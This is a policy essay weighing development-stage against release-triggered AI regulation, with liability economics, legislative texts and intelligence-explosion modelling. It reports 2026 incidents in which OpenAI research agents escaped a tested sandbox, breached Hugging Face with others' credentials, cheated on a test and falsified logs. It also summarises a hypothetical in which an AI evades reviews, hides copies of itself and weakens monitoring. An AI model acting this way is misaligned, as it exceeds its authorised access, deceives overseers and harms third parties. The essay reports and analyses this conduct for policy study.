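Of METR's three dangers, only agents pursuing unintended goals appears in the record. None of these incidents involved a thief stealing weights or an employee misusing a model. OpenAI's agents pursued unintended goals at least in a mild form, since they spent days on an unauthorised collective effort to cheat. Anthropic's incidents fit less well. Anthropic regards them as closer to an operational failure, because the models were doing their assigned task and had false information about where they were. This difference did not reduce the harm to the victims, but it affects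 what a rule should require. Checking the network connections would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, an isolated environment, even though OpenAI had tested it.

The harm was also far below what California's law and the main federal proposals count as a catastrophic risk. Baker Botts observed in November that the leading laboratories had disclosed no incidents involving widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The documented cases involved stolen credentials, exposed data and repair costs, with no reported injuries. Defenders of tying duties to release can therefore argue that the catastrophic harm these laws are meant to prevent is as speculative as it was in 2024.

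That is true, but it doesn't favour release as the starting point. The transparency reports and safety reviews that apply at release are precautions against the same catastrophes, and legislatures adopted or proposed them without waiting for a released model to cause 50 deaths. If the absence of a catastrophe is a reason not to require a report in February, when the model in the earlier example enters internal use, it is also a reason not to require one in August, when customers get the model. A defender of release-based duties who accepts the August report has to show that the danger is much smaller in February.

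There is a reasonable case that harms before release are still speculative. A released model has millions of users, some of them criminals, and the company no longer chooses its tasks. The most serious alleged harms to people also come from released products. Scripps News reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot hurts children and encourages people to kill themselves or others. A regulator with a small staff would sensibly spend most of its time on released products.

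But the release version of a model can be the safer version. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This supports the defenders' confidence in released products, but it also means that a regulator who examined only the release version would miss the version more likely to compromise infrastructure.

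A law tied to release may also make dangerous testing more common. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran these tests to find out what their models could do before release, and both switched off the usual safeguards to get accurate results. A company with a duty to assess its models before release would have to do the same. A law with a release trigger would therefore encourage the tests but leave the company to decide how safely to run them.

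It is harder to say how common the accidents are. Anthropic found that about one in 23,500 runs in which the model could have reached the internet was affected. At that rate, a million such runs would include about 43 affected ones. The rate could be much lower now that Anthropic has fixed the misconfiguration, or higher for more capable models, and nobody outside the companies has the data to check.

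### How officials responded

SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, and none of the other incidents is known to have led to one. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists deceptive behaviour by a model as a reportable event, along with three events that involve harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives (Goodwin, 2025). Unless a company reported voluntarily, the first summary could omit every incident in the table.

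Officials acted under older and more general laws. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI in October, before the lawsuit. TheWrap reports that he was also examining Anthropic. A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That announcement describes the experimental model as "released", which conflicts with OpenAI's account that the model was internal and never meant for release.

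The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment that agents could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of such tests.

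Neither law depends on release, which supports the defenders' argument that existing law can reach internal conduct. But the allegation about misleading promises is an awkward basis for general policy. A company that had promised nothing about its internal tests would be harder to sue on that ground, so relying on such claims could lead companies to say less.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI wanted to work with the state on industry-wide safety standards. If the problem is as widespread as he says, a common rule would treat the companies more evenly than a lawsuit against one of them.

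### Did existing law and the companies deal with it?

Defenders of the release trigger can point out that companies and a state attorney general dealt with each of the main incidents without an AI law on internal use, and faster than a legislature could have acted. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to the police, and the attorney general sued. OpenAI shut down the research model, delayed its largest planned training run and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. Anthropic halted its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and then published its findings.

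The companies' pauses are the weakest part of this reply, because they came after the harm, and OpenAI had warnings before it. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, investigators traced it to the cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

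Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them should have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also had a better precaution available. It already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) concludes that companies with a commercial interest in moving quickly should not set their own standards. OpenAI's report, published after he wrote, strengthened his case.

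Computer-crime law does not fill the gap well. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally or knowingly. Prosecutors would have trouble applying it to a company whose agents did something nobody there wanted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he believes OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

Civil liability is a better candidate, and economists have a standard way of asking when it is enough. In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell compared making a company pay after an accident with making it take precautions beforehand. Liability works by giving the company a reason to prevent harm, so it works only as far as the company expects to pay. Shavell identified four conditions that decide between the two approaches:

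- Who knows more about the risk. If the company knows more than the regulator, liability is better, because it lets the company choose its precautions.
- Whether the company can pay for the harm. If it can't, it will treat the worst accidents as cheaper than they are, which favours regulation.
- Whether the company might escape a lawsuit. If victims don't know who harmed them, or never notice, this favours regulation too.
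- What each approach costs to run. This usually favours liability, since courts become involved only after harm occurs, while everyone has to comply with a regulation.

A formula combines the two conditions about payment. If an accident causes harm *H*, the company can pay at most *W*, and the chance that a victim successfully sues is *q*, the company expects to pay *q* times the smaller of *H* and *W*. The following examples use invented figures for a company that could pay up to $20 billion.

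| Accident | Harm | Chance of a successful suit | Company expects to pay | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim knows who did it | $5 million | 90% | $4.5 million | 90% |
| Victim never notices | $5 million | 10% | $0.5 million | 10% |
| Catastrophe | $200 billion | 90% | $18 billion | 9% |

In the last case, a precaution that cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would be worth $1 billion a year to society but only $90 million a year to the company. If it cost $300 million, a company that cared only about liability would not take it. The risk of losing customers and its reputation would give the company more reason to be careful, but this too is limited by what the company has to lose.

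Hugging Face resembles the first row, since it noticed the attack and soon learned who was responsible. Anthropic's incidents would have belonged in the second row if it had not disclosed them. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had detected nothing, and in late July it was still trying to contact the third. The 2026 incidents therefore most clearly meet the condition that whoever causes harm may escape a lawsuit. That condition applies especially to smaller harms, which are the kind that have occurred.

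The largest AI companies could pay for harm at the statutory threshold, so the condition about ability to pay, which critics of liability usually stress, matters less there. American regulators value a life at about $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, so 50 deaths come to around $650 million, and the threshold for property damage is $1 billion. Even the largest companies could not come close to paying for a pandemic or an attack on a national power grid. A laboratory with no revenue and a few hundred million dollars left from its investors could pay for much less, and several of the duties in the main American laws and bills would not apply to it.

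The penalties now at stake are small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the free model access METR estimates it used during its investigation. The court could count many more violations, and an order to change OpenAI's practices or give up profits could cost the company far more. Such orders would be a stronger deterrent than the fine, but they are hard to predict.

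Shavell's condition about knowledge supports the defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic know much more about their models than any official does, and a regulator who wrote detailed rules in 2025 might well have required only an isolated test environment, which OpenAI had. This is a good argument against prescribing how companies must contain their models, but a poor one against making them report incidents, because reporting gives the regulator the company's information and doesn't require the regulator to choose the precautions. Reporting also costs little to administer when it covers only a few large companies. Shavell did not treat liability and regulation as mutually exclusive, and an incident report would help victims sue.

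How much a reporting duty would have helped in July depends partly on its deadline. If the law had required OpenAI to report the compromise it found on 5 July within 72 hours, the state would have known by 8 July, three days before the main attack on Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even with the shorter deadline, officials might have missed the danger, as OpenAI's own responders did. A rule that kept the tests stopped until someone had explained the compromise would have been more likely to prevent the attack, but it would have given the state a say in how OpenAI ran its research.

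## Would rules on development invite regulatory overreach?

Critics of development-stage rules fear that once officials can influence how a company runs its research, they will use that power for more than the dangers that justified it. This fear of overreach takes several forms, which have different defenders and call for different remedies. Licensing could leave a few firms and the state in control of AI. Officials could stop harmless work based on a guess about where it leads. Emergency powers could spread to ordinary research, and compulsory disclosure could intrude on speech and trade secrets.

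### Who would hold the power?

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), which began as a review of the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, sets out the fear about concentration most fully. Howard points out that someone who holds the whole model can retrain it, study its internals and use it without restrictions, while a customer can do only what the company's interface allows. Because nobody can rule out misuse of the whole model, Howard argues, a regulator who insists on safety has to let only the few licensed firms keep it and confine everyone else to the interface.

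Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, those firms could become more powerful than any state, and outsiders would try to gain access by theft, bribery or blackmail. Incumbents would also have a strong incentive to capture the licensing board, which he says could become the most powerful body in the world. If progress stalls instead, he expects the rules to be unnecessary and slightly harmful, but tolerable.

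This argument is strong against a licence to develop, which decides who may build, but weak against a reporting duty, because filing a quarterly summary doesn't take away anyone's access to AI. Howard himself favoured some disclosure, including a rule that anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure should disclose it, with advance audits for the riskiest connections.

Howard's premise also creates a problem for defenders of the release trigger, because the unrestricted model that worries him is inside the company, where a release trigger imposes the fewest duties. His remedy was to let people publish powerful models openly. Requiring approval before release would work against that remedy, because the company would keep the full version while everyone else waited for permission.

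He also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do no harm until someone uses them. That was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now, when training often involves running the model as an agent with tools. In May 2026, agents in an OpenAI research workload used other people's credentials on Hugging Face.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that large companies often welcome regulation because they can absorb its cost and newcomers can't. It argues that rules based on model size or computing power inherently favour large players. But at $200 an hour, the 2,000 hours a year estimated earlier for quarterly summaries would cost about $400,000, or 0.3 percent of the $140 million rental bill for a training run at the threshold. A developer below the threshold would pay nothing.

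Outside assessment would cost more, although the FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessors only for the very largest developers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the pseudonymous newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could create a queue that works like a ban. This is a guess, since no market for such assessors exists yet. The bill's sponsors evidently share the worry, because the bill orders a yearly government report on barriers to entry. The newsletter also cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the bill, which fits Cato's account of incumbents.

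### Would officials stop harmless work?

Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation in May 2026, Castro replied that a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing than to a drug. American law generally punishes fraud or defamation after publication and does not require approval first.

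His other objections concern delay and politics. He notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while companies often develop models in months. He expects that once companies need permission, technical decisions will become political and laboratories will compete on their standing with regulators. He also doubts that requiring permission would help, because foreign companies would keep publishing capable models.

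Nearly all of Castro's argument concerns a requirement to get permission before release. He does not discuss duties on internal use, and he supports government testing of advanced models through voluntary partnerships. People who cite him in support of tying duties to release are relying on an argument against required permission, the heaviest duty that could apply at release.

The Cato Institute makes a broader argument: people have always feared new technologies, the benefits far outweighed the downsides in every historical case, and AI is too young for anyone to design a sound framework. The claim about benefits is too strong, as asbestos and leaded petrol show. The claim about timing is more persuasive, especially before release, because officials have to forecast what a half-trained model will be able to do but can read test results for a finished one. That is a good reason to use stop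 orders sparingly during training, but it isn't an argument against asking the company for the results it already has.

California's SB 1047 would have placed extensive duties on AI developers without requiring a licence. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could be fully shut down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred both use and release if the risk was unreasonable.

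No official would have approved anything in advance. The developer would have written its own protocol, and the attorney general could have sought penalties only after actual harm or theft, or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. An earlier version would have created a new state agency, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024. The standard remained open-ended. A court would have decided years later whether a risk was "unreasonable", and a cautious company might have held back harmless work.

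Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by size and cost, though smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection is about overreach, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he didn't propose moving the duties to release. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires reports on internal use. The veto is therefore poor evidence that he opposed regulating development. Because the bill never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have slowed research as its academic critics feared.

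### Do emergency powers spread?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the best American example of an old power stretched to cover AI development. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president broad powers over private companies for national defence, to require developers to report on their largest AI projects. The duty applied during training, so it was a rule on development.

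Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quoted Senator Mike Rounds, who objected that there was no national emergency on AI. A brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University called Biden's order a significant overreach of the president's authority and a bad precedent for using the Defense Production Act beyond its scope. According to The Washington Times (2024), Biden had already used the act to increase vaccine production, ease a shortage of baby formula and promote renewable energy. Representative Nancy Mace complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset".

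The critics were right that a broad emergency law invites overreach, but the government made modest use of the power. It collected information and stopped nobody from training a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

The problem was the legal basis more than the stage of development. A president had claimed authority over AI under a law that Congress wrote in 1950 for other purposes. The Cato Institute itself argues that significant AI policy should come through legislation. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act meet that standard, as would the FRONTIER Act.

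### Speech and trade secrets

Mace also feared that developers would have to hand sensitive and proprietary data to the Commerce Department, where hackers had stolen staff emails the year before. Others object to compulsory disclosure itself, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak.

American courts take objections to forced disclosure seriously. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that X, the social media company, would probably win its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A statement that a model passed or failed a particular test looks more like the factual information that governments can require. A company forced to declare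 whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable would have a better case against the rule, since reasonable people disagree about that.

Concern about regulatory overreach doesn't favour starting duties at release. At the end of 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data once they make a system available to Californians. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took trade secrets. Public reports at release reveal more to competitors than a confidential summary of internal use does, so a developer worried about its secrets has more reason to object to the public reports.

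The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets a company redact trade secrets and security details from the published versions of its assessments if it describes and justifies each cut. It also exempts the assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests. These provisions address the risk from competitors but not from the hackers Mace mentions, because Commerce could still demand the unredacted material. The exposure would be worst under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because officials could also request model weights, which would give away the model itself if leaked.

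### What the government did in June 2026

In May 2026 a leaked draft of an executive order alarmed the industry. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described reports that developers would have to give the government new models 90 days before public launch, and that some companies had argued for 14 days. Under a 90-day rule, the developer in the earlier example would have had to hand over its model, due out on 1 August, by 3 May.

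Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the signing was delayed. AI Central's *Free to Build* attributes the delay to lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the final order, signed on 2 June, cut the period to at most 30 days and left participation voluntary. This suggests that the industry can resist overreach when it sees a draft in time.

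The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* adds that Anthropic saw a complete block as the only way to comply. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access stopped on 12 June, Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed on 1 July.

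The Economist thought the government was making up rules as it went along. Some observers suspected a grudge against Anthropic, which had recently quarrelled with the Pentagon. That suspicion eased when the administration appeared to press OpenAI to limit one of its models too. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that these steps together amounted to licensing, and that the export controls were an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

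In May, Castro warned that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone differently if the government could easily hold up the company's commercial products. Within weeks the government did hold them up, which makes his fear of politicised decisions the best-supported part of the overreach argument.

But the halt affected a product that had already reached customers, so it is at least as much an argument against pre-release approval as against development-stage rules. The American AI Security Act would require a review before a first release, which would create a regular opportunity for the kind of pressure Anthropic faced in June. A law that kept every duty at release but required approval at that point would not solve this problem.

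American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order's ban on access for "any foreign national" could also cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. In that case the order would restrict internal use too, though the release still seems to have prompted the order.

The government also did all this under existing law, without an AI statute, so leaving AI development unregulated did not protect Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control statute, exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that agency actions normally face.

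In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also published by Cato, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to keep the incoming Congress to light rules. The threat is credible because the Democrats will hold about 56 Senate seats and need 67 votes to override a veto. But a veto can't block executive action, and the halt came from the executive branch of an administration that calls its approach light-touch.

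### Which government may regulate development?

Some opponents of development-stage rules have focused on state regulation. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but let them regulate deployed systems and enforce general laws. AI Central took this as a sign that the federal government would regulate how people use AI and let developers decide how to build it.

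That reading leaves out the federal duties the draft would have put on large developers, including published frameworks and outside assessments, which would have moved much of the regulation to Washington. It also leaves out the draft's definition of development, which covered everything a developer does or directs before deployment. The safety test that the company in the example finishes in July for an August release counts as development under that definition, so the draft would have displaced a state law requiring the test even though release triggers the duty. Saxena reports that Trahan's office listed AB 2013, the training-data law, among the laws the draft would displace, and AB 2013 is also tied to release. The draft's line between development and use is therefore closer to use-only regulation than to a release trigger.

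Respondents disagreed about who should regulate. Public Citizen, a consumer group, condemned the draft for taking protective powers from the states, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. In July, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws on those subjects stand. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA, a technology trade group that wants a single set of national rules, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Few of those concern frontier AI development.

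A single federal rule would spare companies conflicting demands, but it would not obviously reduce the danger of overreach. Incumbents or a hostile president would gain more by controlling one regulator with sole authority than by controlling one of several with partial authority. Howard's worry about a powerful licensing board applies most directly to a national one.

### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

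Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act's July text, which sets out the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power, is the most detailed attempt so far to let the government halt development or internal use while limiting that power.

The Secretary may first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a full finding or a technical assessment. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there isn't time. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding.

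A company can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary may have chosen the officer who hears the case.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued. A federal court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

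If Commerce had used this power against Anthropic on 12 June, the provisional order could have lasted until 27 July. A final order issued that day could have lasted until 25 October, for a total of 135 days. The real halt lasted 19 days, and a halt of that length would have ended before a court could examine it on ordinary grounds. The time limits would have mattered only if the dispute had gone on much longer.

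The limits answer Mace's complaint about powers without a sunset and partly answer the fear of official guesswork. On a literal reading, a model becomes a frontier model only once its training has passed 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not stop a project at the planning stage. But an "imminent catastrophic risk" is defined as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Because "imminent" describes the risk, not the harm, a Secretary could argue that a model presents such a risk today even if the deaths might be years away. Congress could close this gap by requiring that the harm itself be imminent.

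The size threshold keeps ordinary research fairly safe from section 8, but research inside a large company is less safe. Unless it says otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the named model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Companies often use one model's outputs to train the next, so a single order could freeze much of a laboratory's programme. A university that had downloaded the weights would probably not be bound, because the order applies only to the company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them.

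Another clause, which bears directly on what happened in June, would make Section 8 the only means by which any federal officer, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an order that bypassed Section 8, a protection that companies lack without a statute. But the clause would cover only restrictions based on that risk. Officials who wanted to use export controls again could cite concern about foreign access to sensitive technology and argue that the clause did not apply.

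The largest unanswered fear is that decisions will be politicised. The Secretary of Commerce serves the president and heads the department that halted Anthropic's models. An Under Secretary for AI Security must be consulted but does not have to agree. The Economist suggested instead that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and industry bodies under government oversight should do the technical evaluation, as in finance and electric power. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering an independent regulator of this kind.

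Defenders of the release trigger might accept section 8 for released products and ask Congress to remove development and internal use from it. The case for this is weaker than it looks, because wrongly halting a released model also takes it away from every customer who relies on it, as happened to Anthropic's customers, while a wrongful order against internal use mainly harms the company, which loses research time. But if the Secretary abused the power over internal use, it would be harder to spot, because no customers would complain and the act requires public notice only of final orders.

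The power could also make companies more guarded in their reporting, because a frank quarterly summary of internal risk gives the Secretary grounds for an order against the company that filed it. To encourage candour, a legislature could bar the government from basing an order on a voluntary disclosure alone, though that rule would be hard to defend in an emergency.

### A judge's order

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would require a court order to suspend a model. Reuters reports that the Commerce Department could seek the order from a judge of the federal district court in Washington, and that no other department, agency or officer could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and exceed the usual threshold for catastrophic risk.

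| | Export controls of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a halt | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| When a court can examine it | Little ordinary review at any point | After a final order; constitutional claims earlier | Before the halt |
| Applies to internal use | Possibly, through foreign staff | Yes | Apparently yes |

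Of the three, Anthropic's version best answers the fear of political decisions, since a judge with life tenure has little to gain from punishing a company that has fallen out with the Pentagon. Federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, and can do so for up to 14 days without hearing the other side, which counters the usual objection that courts are too slow. A harder problem is that the judge would have to rule on technical evidence that the government might not have or might not understand.

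Anthropic has an obvious interest, because it was the target in June and the law would bind it. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* makes the opposite complaint to Castro's, that the conditions for a halt are too narrow to protect people. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

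This year's incidents lend some support to Truthout's complaint. Nobody died in the July attack on Hugging Face. Under section 8, a Secretary might have stretched the definition to cover a model that had evaded control, but under Anthropic's draft, a judge would probably have asked for evidence of a billion-dollar danger and found none. The limits that keep officials from halting harmless research would probably also have left OpenAI's tests running.

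## Does a possible intelligence explosion inside one company defeat the case?

Fear of overreach is a good reason for light rules if the danger inside a company is modest. Some researchers expect the danger to become very large within a few years through an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability that begins when AI does AI research. If this happened inside one company before outsiders saw a product, duties tied to release would start after the events they were meant to govern.

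Stix and colleagues made the argument at length in April 2025. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI does better research, which produces better AI, so progress speeds up.
3. The strongest systems work inside the company first.
4. Before any release, the company gains power that no outsider can check, or its staff lose control of the AI.
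5. A release trigger therefore starts the duties too late, or never, if the company releases nothing.

Of the four premises, the best supported is that companies use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. GPT-4 was an early example, and Claude Mythos is a more recent one. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had still not released it to the public four months later. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of release, because how a company uses its best system today affects which products exist later and how soon. The other three premises need more argument.

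### How could control fail before release?

In one of the two scenarios Stix and colleagues describe, the AI itself gains power. A company tells a system to improve AI research, and the system cuts the cost of training to a third. The staff are impressed and give it more computing power and less supervision. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal, all of which slow the research down. Each time it quietly gets round one of them, it does better at its task, so training rewards the evasion. Eventually it hides copies of itself, weakens the monitoring and influences the training of its successors.

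In the other scenario, the AI obeys, but only a few people control it. An executive and some trusted researchers could use a system far ahead of everyone else's to dominate markets or, in the extreme case, to seize a government. A conventional coup needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse or talk. An explosion driven by better software might not require new data centres, so Stix and colleagues expect no warning sign visible to outsiders.

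These scenarios are hypothetical, and the first depends on an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and conceals them. Stix and colleagues cite experiments in which models did this, but incompetently and in controlled settings. In the 2026 incidents, agents went further by evading restrictions and falsifying logs outside any such experiment. But they did so to pass a test, and nobody has shown that a system tried to gain lasting power over its developer.

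Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI improves itself, limited only by computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company warned that rare faults in a model's goals could then compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a narrower argument, which does not depend on an AI taking over from inside the laboratory. It accepts that an AI could take over more easily after public release than before, but argues that the AI a company uses for research helps build the next one, so a fault in its goals may pass to a successor that is much harder to stop. A safety test at release might then come too late, because a sufficiently capable successor could behave well during the test, or the company might feel unable to withhold something so useful. This part of the argument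 is persuasive if AI does most of the building. If human researchers still choose the training methods and check the results, they have many chances to notice the fault before release.

### When does progress feed on itself?

To show the scale, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, the AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, normally triples each year, and that an AI research system makes it grow ninefold instead. A year of progress would then take six months, because nine is three squared. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold annual gain, with a year of progress taking four months. Both figures describe a single speed-up, but an intelligence explosion requires each speed-up to cause another.

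A simple model shows when that happens. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all its research. Let *R* be the total research done so far and *S* the software efficiency, meaning how much AI work each chip delivers. Two assumptions connect them:

- *S* = *R*^*r*, so each doubling of total research doubles efficiency *r* times.
- *R* grows at rate *S*, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

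Going from *R* to 2*R* takes an amount of research proportional to *R*, done at a speed proportional to *R*^*r*, so the time needed is proportional to *R*^(1−*r*). Because the next doubling starts from twice as much research, it takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long. Each doubling is therefore quicker than the last if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

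The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 14 months | 81 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5 weeks | 23 months |
| 1.6 | 0.66 times | 3 days | 12 months |

The small difference between an *r* of 0.8 and an *r* of 1.2 has enormous consequences. But at *r* = 1.2 the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 31 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall below 1 at some point as the company approached physical limits. Nobody knows how far off that point is.

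### How good are the estimates of *r*?

The most prominent recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It relies on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three areas of AI research. The central values of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

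Chan and colleagues calculate what the average of these estimates would imply after full automation. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

This calculation uses 1.40 for how much extra researchers speed up the work and 1.01 for how quickly ideas get harder to find, which gives an *r* of about 1.39 (1.40 divided by 1.01). But a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' own warning that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed, as in the simple model, and *r* stayed at 1.39, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, which is slower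 but would still give a legislature little time.

The supply of AI researchers probably would not limit an intelligence explosion inside one company. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. At roughly 500,000 tokens for a day's research, that equals the daily work of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models do.

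A more serious problem is that the estimates of *r* use data from years when companies were also buying many more chips. Some software improvements help only at large scale, so some of the gains attributed to software may also have required the extra hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only until the company's computing power becomes the limit. After that, capability stops rising however many AI researchers the company runs.

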